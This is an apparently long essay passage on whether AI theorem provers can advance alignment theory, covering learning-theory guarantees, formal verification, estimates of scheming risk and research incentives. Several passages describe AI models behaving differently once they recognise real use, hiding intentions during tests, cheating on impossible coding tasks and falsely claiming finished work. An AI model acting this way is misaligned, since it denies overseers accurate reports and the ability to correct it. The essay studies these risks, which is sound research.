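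Testing AI directly on alignment theory would be a better way to measure its ability than inferring it from a list of publications. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, drafts and code from a completed research project and comparing how well they and people continue it. A similar test could give an agent only the uncorrected version of a paper with an error in its main theorem and ask whether the theorem is true. The first version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had such an error, which three researchers later found, but current models may have seen the correction in training, so the test would need a more recent mistake.

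## What does a proof leave unsettled about a real AI system?

Alignment researchers would most like a prover to prove a theorem of the form "if training satisfies condition A, the trained system has property B." Lean could check the proof, but a developer would still have to find out whether their training satisfies A, whether B is what people wanted, and whether anything outside the mathematics could make the guarantee fail.

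### One theorem and three ways it can miss

A textbook result from learning theory already has this form. Before seeing any data, a developer lists N possible models. The developer then collects n requests at random from those that users will send, and training picks a model from the list that answers all n harmlessly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of future requests that this model answers harmfully is at most

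$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If a model answers more than a share $\epsilon$ of requests harmfully, its chance of giving no harmful answers to n random requests is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The chance that any such model among the N possible ones does this is at most $Ne^{-\epsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the bound. With a million possible models and 21,000 requests, the developer can be 99.9% sure that the share of harmful answers is at most 0.1%.

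Real training rarely meets Condition A. Developers collect their data before release, and users change what they ask for once they learn what a model can do. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. His team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they also trained it on some poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

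A theorist can allow for this in the statement. If at most a share $\tau$ of real requests are of kinds missing from the sample, the bound rises by at most $\tau$. For example, if 5% of real requests are for poems and the sample contained none, the guarantee weakens from 0.1% to about 5.1%. This guarantee is poor but true, and the developer now knows to measure $\tau$. If the model can recognise real use, for example from the date, and behaves differently then, every real request is of a kind missing from the sample and the guarantee disappears.

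Property B may also be the wrong one. A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for rude answers, but over a billion requests it allows a million harmful ones, and even one catastrophic answer could be too many. The theorem also counts any answer that the developer's checkers judged harmless as harmless, so an answer that fools them passes. The Alignment Research Center lists "something to align to" as an ingredient of its plan, meaning a mathematically well-defined function, however slow to compute, that scores how good a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world are.

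Finally, the theorem describes a model as something that receives one request and gives one answer. A user could split a dangerous project into ten requests that each look harmless, and the model could help with all ten without giving an answer that meets the theorem's definition of harmful. The theorem also leaves out the computer that runs the model. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one part of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the part next to it. If those bits store a network's weights, the network that runs differs from the one the developer tested. Theorists can add such attacks to the formal model only after someone has thought of them.

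Some researchers want to close this gap by including the physical world in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI is to build systems that provably meet human-specified requirements. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls for proofs that the laws of physics make a given harm impossible, since even a very clever AI has to obey those laws.

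The laws of physics are the easier part of such a proof. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't help anyone make smallpox, an engineer would need a definition of every dangerous sequence, including fragments that someone could join later, and assumptions about what customers do after delivery. Sceptics note that nobody has such a proof for today's synthesis machines, even though it would be worth a lot of money regardless of any worry about AI. This argument is weaker now that proofs are easier to produce, because the difficulty of proving may once have been part of the reason nobody had one. An engineer would still have to describe the customers' behaviour before a prover could start.

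### A theorem as large as the network

The learning theorem doesn't mention any particular network. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, considered what it would take to prove something about one. His *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) sketches a permanent solution with four parts: a formal theory of what "aligned" means, a fair process for finding out people's values, training methods, and tools for formal verification. With all four, someone could write "this system is fully aligned" as a theorem and try to prove it.

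A theorem about a real AI system would have to contain the system. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so Leike estimates that the theorem would take up at least 175 gigabytes. It would have to cover about $10^{10000}$ possible inputs, most of which are random noise. It would also need a specification of values, which would be fuzzy and might take the form of a second neural network with its own faults. It isn't clear what a proof relative to a faulty specification would achieve.

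The size of Leike's theorem is less daunting than it was in 2022. At 50 characters a line, the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof come to a little under a gigabyte, so just stating Leike's theorem would take about 200 times as much text, which computers can store. The number of inputs isn't an obstacle in itself, since ordinary theorems about whole numbers cover infinitely many cases. Researchers still lack an explanation of why the network behaves well that is much shorter than the network itself. Leike expects that verification may come to resemble interpretability, where researchers first understand every neuron and then use that knowledge to write a far more compact proof.

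A small challenge shows how a compact proof can come about. A software verification specialist at Anthropic, who doubted that proofs about large networks would ever be practical, offered $1,000 for a proof about a small one that recognised handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The proof had to show how much the network's output could change if someone altered the last bit of a single pixel, and it could not involve running the network. Entrants could choose the weights.

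One reader suggested making the first layer round every pixel to black or white. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing the last bit never moves a pixel across the midpoint, and the answer is zero. The specialist was happy to pay if this worked, but pointed out that it was very unlike any safety proof that people care about. The proof is short because the designer chose a network that is easy to prove things about, which is a sensible strategy in general. But that choice was possible only because the network didn't need to notice small differences between pixels.

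In the learning theorem, the number of examples needed depends on how compactly the trained model can be described. If training can produce any setting of 175 billion one-byte parameters, ln N is about $10^{12}$, and a guarantee of 1% takes roughly 97 trillion examples. To get the same guarantee from a million examples, the developer would need a list of models small enough that 1.8 kilobytes can specify any model on it. Sharper theorems need fewer examples, but they usually also require the trained network to be simple in some sense, and someone has to show that it is.

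The same theorem suggests a way around Leike's problem. Its statement takes one line however large the network is, because it is about how the developer chooses and tests a model rather than about the weights. The theorems about debate are similar. But such theorems need assumptions about training, whereas a proof about a finished set of weights would hold however the developer had found them.

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that certifying alignment over unlimited inputs is impossible, for two reasons. First, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. For simple feedforward networks the question is decidable but NP-hard. Second, a fast check that never passes an unsafe system can't also pass every safe one.

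These results are less discouraging than the paper's title suggests, because they apply to procedures that must give a verdict on any system submitted to them. A developer needs a proof for only one system and can design that system with the proof in mind. Rice's theorem also applies to compression software, yet an AI proved a widely used compression library correct for every input. A developer can also tolerate a check that wrongly rejects some safe systems, as long as it accepts a useful one.

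### From theory to engineering

Kosoy objected to the digit challenge that her kind of theory would never include a particular dataset in a theorem. She wants to start from general assumptions about the world, such as that its fundamental laws are simple, and about people, such as that they are approximately rational in some defined sense. She accepts that the theory is only as good as these assumptions, and expects it to reach real systems in stages:

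1. Theorists study mathematical models.
2. They combine the theory with experiments to get models that fit what researchers observe.
3. Engineers keep track of every difference between the models and reality, and make sure that each is small or doesn't matter.
4. Testers, who use formal verification among other methods, arrange each test so that the system is safe to run even if it has bugs.

Each stage can send people back to an earlier one.

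For the learning theorem, the first stage gives the bound containing $\tau$, which assumes that the model answers every unfamiliar request harmfully. Experiments would probably improve on this bound. If they showed that the model answers 2% of unfamiliar requests harmfully, a 5% share of such requests would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers, rather than 5. Engineers could then monitor live requests and suspend the service whenever the unfamiliar share rose above 5%. This assurance is much more useful than the original theorem, but it depends on the measured 2%. If the model was hiding its intentions during the experiments, that figure could be meaningless, and checking the proof would not reveal this.

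The verification specialist replied to Kosoy that proofs about simplified systems can't give reliable guarantees about large ones with complicated emergent behaviour, largely because realistic assumptions are hard to formalise. Kosoy thought they differed more in degree than in kind. She expects developers to choose designs that make proofs easier. In one such design, a heuristic part of the AI proposes actions and must prove each one safe before a rigorous part allows it. A strong prover would make this design much more practical. The design would still need a formal definition of a safe action, and the digit challenge shows how easily a system can satisfy a narrow definition.

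Provers can also help theorists replace implausible assumptions. Suppose an argument assumes that a model trained only to predict text never behaves strategically. Nobody could justify so broad a claim about real models, but a theorist can use the prover to check whether the conclusion still follows from a weaker premise, and then from a still weaker one. A field that recorded the premises behind each alignment method could measure its progress by how many of the implausible ones it had replaced.

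Resolution's plans are consistent with this more limited use of theorems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to show companies pairs of algorithms, with a proof or a small experiment showing that one works and the other fails "in some toy setting". The companies would then try to replicate the result with their own systems, parts of which Resolution may never see. But he also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work. The theorem on prover-estimator debate comes closest, but it covers only stable arguments.

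A proof that a method fails in a toy setting may be more informative than a proof that it works. If an oversight method fails even with a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power, more realistic judges and debaters are unlikely to make it work. A method that succeeds under those conditions may still fail without them. A proof of success may be more informative when the toy setting is harsher than reality, for example because it allows an adversary that no training process would produce. So an entry in a question bank should record, for each assumption, whether it makes the method's task easier or harder than in practice.

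### Evidence that Lean can't weigh

A company has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. This produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. They ask what could go wrong even if none of the AIs helping with the assessment is scheming.

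They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are like this. Nobody can write down the exact criteria for deciding whether a photo contains a bus, but people do it reliably and can therefore supervise an AI that does it. By contrast, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Physicists could correct their mistake because experiments could contradict it, but an alignment team that wrongly declares a powerful model safe might learn of the mistake only after releasing the model.

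A proof still leaves researchers the task of measuring what they care about in a real AI system. Nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do enormous harm and see whether it does, so they have to use proxies. These include honesty tests, experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and theorems about toy systems. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the model in question.

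The other is aggregating correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI personas work. A calculation shows how much this matters. Start with even odds that the model is scheming. If the theory is right, each paper is twice as likely to have a reassuring result for a safe model as for a scheming one. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that reassuring results would then be just as likely for a scheming model. The probability becomes

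$$\frac{0.9\times 2^{-10}+0.1}{1+0.9\times 2^{-10}+0.1}\approx 9.2\%.$$

If the ten papers were replaced with ten theorems that rule out scheming completely when the theory is right, the terms with $2^{-10}$ would vanish, but the probability of scheming would fall only to 9.1%. If researchers instead kept the imperfect papers and reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to 1.1%. Theorems would help much more if they relied on different assumptions. Two theorems that each rule out scheming would lower the probability to about 1% if their assumptions were independent and each set had a 10% chance of being wrong.

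Formal work has an advantage here because a Lean theorem lists its hypotheses, so people can see when two theorems share one. The file does not contain the links between those hypotheses and a real model, and those links can also be correlated.

### Which errors more proofs would remove

People make errors in research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research done by AI are likely to be harder to spot. Formal proof would address some of these reasons much more than others.

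It would help most with arguments that people can't follow. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from OpenAI's October release. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Mathematicians can still use the theorem because Lean has checked the proof. But the premises of an alignment proof will be only roughly true of a real system, so alignment theorists have an extra reason to want to understand the proof, which shows where each premise matters.

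Formal proof would also help reviewers handle the volume of AI research, which may push them to work too fast. Lean can check a thousand proofs as rigorously as one, so people only have to read the statements, which is fairly quick if the statements share definitions.

The benefit is more mixed when AI systems learn to produce whatever reviewers approve of. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An AI asked to prove a false statement may try something similar, but persuasive writing won't get a proof through Lean's checks. Its attempts to mislead would then shift to the parts that people still judge, which are the definitions and the explanation in ordinary language.

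AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Lean would reject a strange error in a proof as readily as a familiar one, but it would not catch an error in an experiment, like this one, or a strange error in a definition.

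Proofs help least with the correlation between AI outputs. Agents that share weights and training data may share misconceptions, so ten definitions from the same model may all be wrong in the same way.

Part of the problem of combining evidence might be stated formally. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods of scalable oversight break a claim into steps that together imply it, and so can't properly handle overlapping, uncertain evidence. A theorist could ask for a protocol in which honest AI systems lead a judge to the right probability even when the evidence is correlated. Prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives a joint distribution over subclaims, may be a place to start. People would still have to judge how relevant each experiment is, and experts will sometimes disagree.

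### Whether anyone can state the whole problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that stating the alignment problem is most of the difficulty. By contrast, Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a chess machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end. Researchers therefore knew what they were trying to approximate long before 1997, when a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match. Nobody can describe such a program for alignment, even with unlimited computing power. On this view, a company could probably train a harmless AI with superhuman ability to prove theorems, but nobody would know how to state the alignment problem for it. An AI that could work out the problem for itself would have to understand people and make plans, which would make it dangerous by default.

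Alignment theory so far partly supports them. The 2018 theorem on debate and the FairBot result both have proofs of a few lines, and almost all the work went into the definitions. In Soares's own shutdown problem, it is easy to prove that the conditions contradict each other and hard to decide what to ask for instead. But theorists have stated the problem of obfuscated arguments cleanly and still can't solve it in general. A more recent paper also formalizes Soares's shutdown conditions and bounds the probability that an agent with imperfect learning and planning violates them. So theorists can state substantial parts of the problem, and some of those parts are hard for other reasons.

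The view is much more convincing about the problem as a whole. Leike says a formal theory of alignment would need a definition that researchers generally agree with. The theory would have to cover tasks that the user can't understand, users with inconsistent preferences, and situations with several users and several AI systems. It would also have to settle which part of a complex system is the agent, or avoid the question. The closest work he knew of was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI helps a person pursue a goal that only the person knows. It met few of these requirements.

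Some of the basic concepts are still in dispute. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether "agent" is a good abstraction and, if so, what it means. He also compares asking people for feedback on a superintelligence's decisions to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it is hard to see how a definition of what the dog wants, based on such choices, would extend to the choice of a country.

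Brando Miranda takes nearly the opposite view in *Asking the Right Question*. He sees no principled reason why feelings, values or relationships couldn't be formalized, so for most purposes people could check a short statement and leave the long proof to Lean. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people can follow the proof, but the statement is just that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

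This example is favourable because everyone already agrees on what a whole number is. A word like "manipulation" is a fairer test. For example, a patient might ask an AI assistant for advice about a medicine that works but has a dangerous side effect. The patient thinks there is a 50% chance that it works and a 50% chance that it is dangerous.

One could define manipulation as making any of a person's beliefs less accurate. Suppose an assistant that wants to sell a medicine tells a patient only that it works. The patient's belief about whether it works becomes more accurate, their other beliefs stay the same, and they take a medicine they would have refused if they had known everything about it. By this definition, the assistant has not manipulated the patient.

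Suppose we instead define manipulation as leading people to a choice they wouldn't make with full information. This definition covers the salesman, but not an assistant that invents horror stories to put the patient off the medicine, because a fully informed patient would refuse it too. A definition that includes either kind of behaviour covers both of them. But it also covers an honest assistant that recommends the medicine because it has never heard of the side effect. To exclude that assistant, the definition would have to mention what the assistant knows, and finding out what a neural network knows is an unsolved problem.

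All three definitions are exact enough for Lean, so Miranda is right that there is usually something to write down. But each failed for a reason that only someone who already understood manipulation could have noticed. Three quick attempts don't rule out a good definition, and a general AI model would help find cases like these. Somebody still has to decide which cases count as failures, though, and for a superintelligence's decisions that person may be in the position of Conitzer's dog.

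Miranda writes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and he suspects that people can't hand over to machines the job of knowing what people want. So he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the statement is the important part, but disagrees with them about whether people can get it right. He calls this something that "we're equipped to handle".

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. He debated Irving in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. At the start of the debate, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

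That claim is about institutions as much as mathematics. A good definition might come too late, or companies might ignore it. Resolution will test the mathematical part fairly directly, since it has money, access to strong provers and a plan to look for definitions simple enough to find soon. If theorists elsewhere start using its definitions within a year or two, it will be harder to argue that the problem is too hard to state. If Resolution mostly produces new theorems about existing definitions, Yudkowsky and Soares will seem more likely to be right.

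## Will provable problems draw effort away from central ones?

If Resolution ends up with many new theorems about old definitions, the reason may be that its researchers followed their incentives, not that better definitions are too hard to find. A theorem that Lean has accepted is easy to show to a funder or a journal, while six months of thinking about what "honest answer" should mean may produce nothing to show anyone. Provers strengthen this incentive because they speed up proving theorems much more than finding definitions.

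Working on what is easy to measure or check instead of what matters most is usually called the streetlight effect. The name comes from an old joke in which a drunk man loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

### How a field could drift

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth claims that most alignment researchers already work on problems where progress is easier, rather than on the central ones. He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small results, so he continues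 and his funders keep paying him.

Neither Alice nor Bob has behaved unreasonably, but people like Bob gradually come to outnumber people like Alice. Suppose that 90% of Bobs and 30% of Alices stay in the field each year. A field that started with equal numbers would have 27 Bobs for every Alice after three years.

Wentworth also describes how one person's attention can shift from a hard question to an easier one. Carol realises that tampering could make some failures undetectable, and wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't depend on trusting the sensors at all. She can't see where to begin, so within seconds she turns back to an easier question, and only afterwards finds a reason why it is worth her time.

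Theorists have proved some of their best results on Bob's topic, but Wentworth objects to people choosing problems because they are easy, not to formal work as such. He praises the ILIAD conference because most people there seemed able to find a way into the hard problems. A prover matters to this argument because it makes many problems easy that used to be hard.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and many readers disagreed. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Leo Gao recalls language researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and so made no progress on real understanding. That position became much harder to defend as the networks improved. Wentworth accepts that progress on a hard problem can look indirect, but thinks people can often tell when work will stop mattering once somebody solves the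 rest of the problem. A later reviewer of his post wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritising tractable problems.

The reviewer has a point, because the man in the joke knows that his keys are in the park, whereas alignment researchers disagree about which problems are central. If there is a reasonable chance that the provable problems are central, and a prover can attempt them quickly, it makes sense to try them first. It stops making sense if researchers keep working on the same provable problems for years.

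Difficult theory can be a distraction too. Another commenter worries that theorists working on the foundations of agency can't reliably tell whether they are approaching something useful or just producing attractive mathematics. Lean doesn't help them tell, since it would accept a valid proof in either case.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have described more exactly how rewards pull people away from unmeasured work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure some better than others. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

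In a simple version of the model, a worker divides time between two tasks. An hour on either is equally tiring, but the employer can observe the results of only one, and only roughly. If the employer pays a bonus b for each unit of measured output, only time spent on the measured task earns a bonus, so the worker spends every hour on it, however small b is. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even though one task can be measured. This requires workers who will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, as most researchers will.

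Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for the same person's time. On this view, alignment funders should be wary of paying for theorems because definitions are hard to assess.

A prover can also change which work a reward system favors, even if the system's rules stay the same. Suppose a theorist earns one point for a theorem, which takes a month, and five points for a definition that colleagues adopt, which takes five months. Both kinds of work earn a point a month. If a prover makes theorems ten times faster, they earn ten points a month while definitions still earn one. Evaluators would have to cut the credit for a theorem to a tenth of a point to restore the balance. Braverman defends this kind of adjustment by arguing that if someone discovered at noon how to make gold,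 nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for valuing it at much less by dinner.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, says in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that the hard part of his most innovative paper was sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. Once he had the right definitions, the proof was straightforward. He never submitted that paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to settle a classical conjecture in his field, and that result made his reputation. He writes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions are worth "zero points". This is one person's account of his own career, but it matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

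Alignment funding only partly fits this pattern. Kosoy's funding request for her learning-theoretic agenda raised nothing, and one commenter on Wentworth's post says that if good work can be illegible for years, it is hard to know whom to fund. But Resolution received its $160 million before it had much to report, and none of the announced conditions requires a certain number of theorems. The grant is therefore fairly close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. The incentive to choose provable problems may be stronger when Resolution next seeks funding.

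AI assistance favors checkable work even when no funder is involved. A prover may settle a variant of a known theorem the same day, while a theorist may still be unsure after months whether a definition of "manipulation" is any good. Theorists who keep choosing the work that gives the quickest answers can gradually move far from the central problems.

### Ten units of effort

How much harm this drift would do depends on how formal and conceptual work combine. Suppose a field has 10 units of human effort a year. It spends f units on formal work, meaning proofs, and c units on conceptual work, meaning definitions and what the theorems imply about real systems. A prover multiplies the formal work by 10. Here are three possible formulas for the field's progress:

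- $\sqrt{10fc}$, where each kind of work makes the other more productive and neither is any use alone.
- $\min(10f, c)$, where progress needs equal amounts of both, and any surplus of one is wasted.
- $10f + c$, where either kind of work can replace the other.

The table gives the progress from four ways of dividing the effort.

| Formal and conceptual effort | $\sqrt{10fc}$ | $\min(10f, c)$ | $10f + c$ |
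|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 and 1 | 9.5 | 1 | 91 |
| 5 and 5 | 15.8 | 5 | 55 |
| 0.9 and 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

Under the square-root formula, the best split with the prover is still 5 and 5, because the factor of 10 improves every split in the same proportion. Under the minimum formula, people should move almost entirely to conceptual work, as in the 100-day project, where a prover 20 times as fast as people cut proving from 60% of the days to 7%. Under the sum formula, everyone should do formal work.

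Under the square-root formula, a drift from 5 units each of formal and conceptual effort to 9 formal and 1 conceptual reduces the field's progress by 40%, to about 9.5. The loss would be hard to notice, because 9.5 is still nearly double the best the field could do before the prover, $\sqrt{5 \times 5} = 5$, and formal output has risen from 5 to 90. Conceptual effort would have to fall to about a quarter of a unit before the field did worse than it had without a prover. Under the minimum formula, the same drift would cut progress to a fifth of what it was before the prover.

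The disagreement about preparing for provers is largely about which formula is closest to the truth. The sum fits questions that somebody has already posed. For example, GPT-6 Astra could improve Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound without anyone writing a new definition. But alignment theory has few such questions, and after a prover has worked through them, more formal effort will achieve little until somebody poses new ones. From then on, the minimum or the square root is probably closer. The very short proofs of the 2018 theorem on debate and the FairBot result point towards the minimum. Prover-estimator debate needed both a new protocol and a substantial proof, which fits the square root better.

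Under an intermediate formula, where progress is $1/(1/(10f) + 1/c)$, the best split is 2.4 for proving and 7.6 for conceptual work. If AI also doubled the value of people's conceptual work, the best split under the minimum formula would move only from 0.9 and 9.1 to 1.7 and 8.3. A prover is a reason to move people into proving only if proofs can largely replace conceptual work. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reject all of these formulas as too generous to formal work, because they doubt that formal results count for much until somebody can state the whole problem.

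### Easier research as a route to harder research

Working on checkable problems first might be a good way to reach the central ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this case in the fifth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about a claim. People have a good record of judging research in physics or biology, but a much weaker one in philosophy or futurism, where experts go on disagreeing.

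Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the checkable research first, especially experiments, and use a huge amount of it to learn when to trust AI with the rest. Automated researchers could test many forms of scalable oversight, study how good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and examine what happens inside the models. He admits that such tests are harder to run on subjects like philosophy, where there are no known correct answers to compare against. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts won't require major uncheckable conceptual advances.

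Provers have a smaller part in this plan than it might seem. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from the formalization itself, from capturing an intuitive idea exactly. No formal method can check whether a formalization captures the idea, and he counts that part as conceptual research. By his classification, most of the effort of writing a question bank therefore belongs to the harder category of research.

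Wentworth had already listed this sort of plan among Carol's excuses. She says that her easier work will help with near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. She could still be right. A reasonable test is whether the easier work would help anyone judge conceptual research later. A theorem about debates over correlated evidence might pass, but the fifth variant of a regret bound probably wouldn't, although it could be worth proving for other reasons.

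The plan also depends on when AI will speed up conceptual work. Suppose the field has 10 units of effort this year and 10 next year, and its progress is the square root of the product of its total formal work and total conceptual work. This year AI multiplies only formal work by 10, but next year it will multiply both kinds by 10. A field that does only formal work this year and only conceptual work next year reaches $\sqrt{100 \times 100} = 100$. A field that divides its effort equally this year, and then chooses the best split next year, reaches 77.5.

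But AI may become too dangerous to use before next year, or events may overtake the research. In that case the field that postponed its conceptual work has made no progress, while the one that divided its effort has made 15.8 units of progress. Postponing produces more expected progress if the chance of this is below about 59%. If AI will only double the value of conceptual work, the threshold falls to about 26%. Many people in alignment would put the risk between those two numbers, or at least wouldn't be confident that it is below 26%.

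### What people learn by formalizing

Defenders of formal work can also say that the model wrongly counts some conceptual work as formal. Trying to formalize an idea exposes confusion in it, which is conceptual progress. For example, someone who has to define "manipulation" exactly will soon find that the obvious definitions don't cover what a dishonest salesman does.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wanted to show that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube, so he wrote the differences out. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found that for nth powers, repeated differences end in the constant n!. This got him no closer to Fermat's Last Theorem,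 but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later.

Even a small benefit of this sort would change the model's result a lot. Suppose each unit of formal effort also produces 0.2 units of conceptual work. Under the square-root formula, a split of 9 formal units and 1 conceptual unit gives $\sqrt{90 \times 2.8} = 15.9$, while the best split, 6.25 and 3.75, gives 17.7. The drift then reduces the field's progress by 10% instead of 40%.

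The benefit isn't automatic, though. Li's definition of aligned preferences compiled in Lean but excluded no AI that met the axioms. Only a reader who asked what the definition ruled out would notice the problem. The benefit may also disappear when an AI does the formalizing. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a young mathematician who compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can trust every plank as you cross, but you have never been down in the valley and don't know why the bridge had to be there. An alignment theorist who receives a finished Lean file from an AI may likewise not know why a definition takes the form it does, and that understanding matters more for a definition than for a proof.

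### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is the closest thing to an observed case, because provers became strong there first. On 11 September, soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration. The text, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be useful landmarks because solving them nearly always produced new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. The medallists fear that producing solutions in bulk will stop this.

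More than 7,200 people signed the statement within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). One of the two respondents, Levent Doğan, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds the complaint odd, because departments counted papers and journals competed for results long before AI. A profession that rewards output, Doğan argues, can hardly object when machines are good at producing it. The other respondent, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, expects machine proofs to be good for mathematics because they will make mathematicians decide what is worth understanding.

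Gowers agrees that there is a crisis but declined to sign. He writes that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and he places himself among the many whose temperament the declaration seems to treat as wrong. His group in Cambridge studies how people find proofs, partly so that computers could do the same. Language models have now removed that motive by proving interesting theorems without such insight. He still thinks the research is valuable, but it lost one of its main uses without anybody chasing easier rewards. The streetlight story leaves out this way for provers to weaken conceptual work.

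Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October, and 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so opinions may have changed since.

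The written answers describe effort moving both toward conceptual work and away from it. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI then immediately found a much shorter one. That respondent now concentrates on concepts. Another spends less time on details and more on the big picture and on formulating problems, but expects AI to catch up there within a year or so. A third finds it harder to justify building theory step by step when AI can solve the test problem at the end by brute force. Brandenberger and colleagues print about half of the written answers, chosen at random, and don't count how many people moved in each direction.

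Some of the answers suggest that researchers may be reluctant to publish question banks. One person has avoided at least two projects for fear that AI would solve a publicly known conjecture in one attempt. Another says that you can no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper, because somebody will take them. If the credit goes to whoever runs the prover first, it is rational for researchers to keep good questions to themselves.

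AI help can also narrow a person's thinking. One respondent who was mostly happy with it noticed that they had missed some obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them. Once they had five ideas from the AI, they found it hard to look for a sixth.

Several proposals try to change what mathematicians get credit for. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants new and compelling "motivated explanations" to earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems used to. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of thirty-two mathematicians at Harvard in October, goes further. It says that proving theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades, and asks departments to credit new questions, research directions, exposition and formalization when they hire and promote. It advises against giving most of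 the credit to whoever proves a result first, particularly if AI could find the argument with little effort. It also suggests that departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans, which would suit young mathematicians who are afraid to reveal theirs.

These are recommendations, and it is too early to know whether departments will follow them. They also face the difficulty that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. A committee can count definitions and explanations as easily as theorems, but if it does, people will use AI to produce a great many. To reward the good ones, somebody has to read and judge them. Braverman welcomes this need for judgment because he thinks deciding which questions matter is now a central part of a mathematician's job.

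### Where the comparison fails

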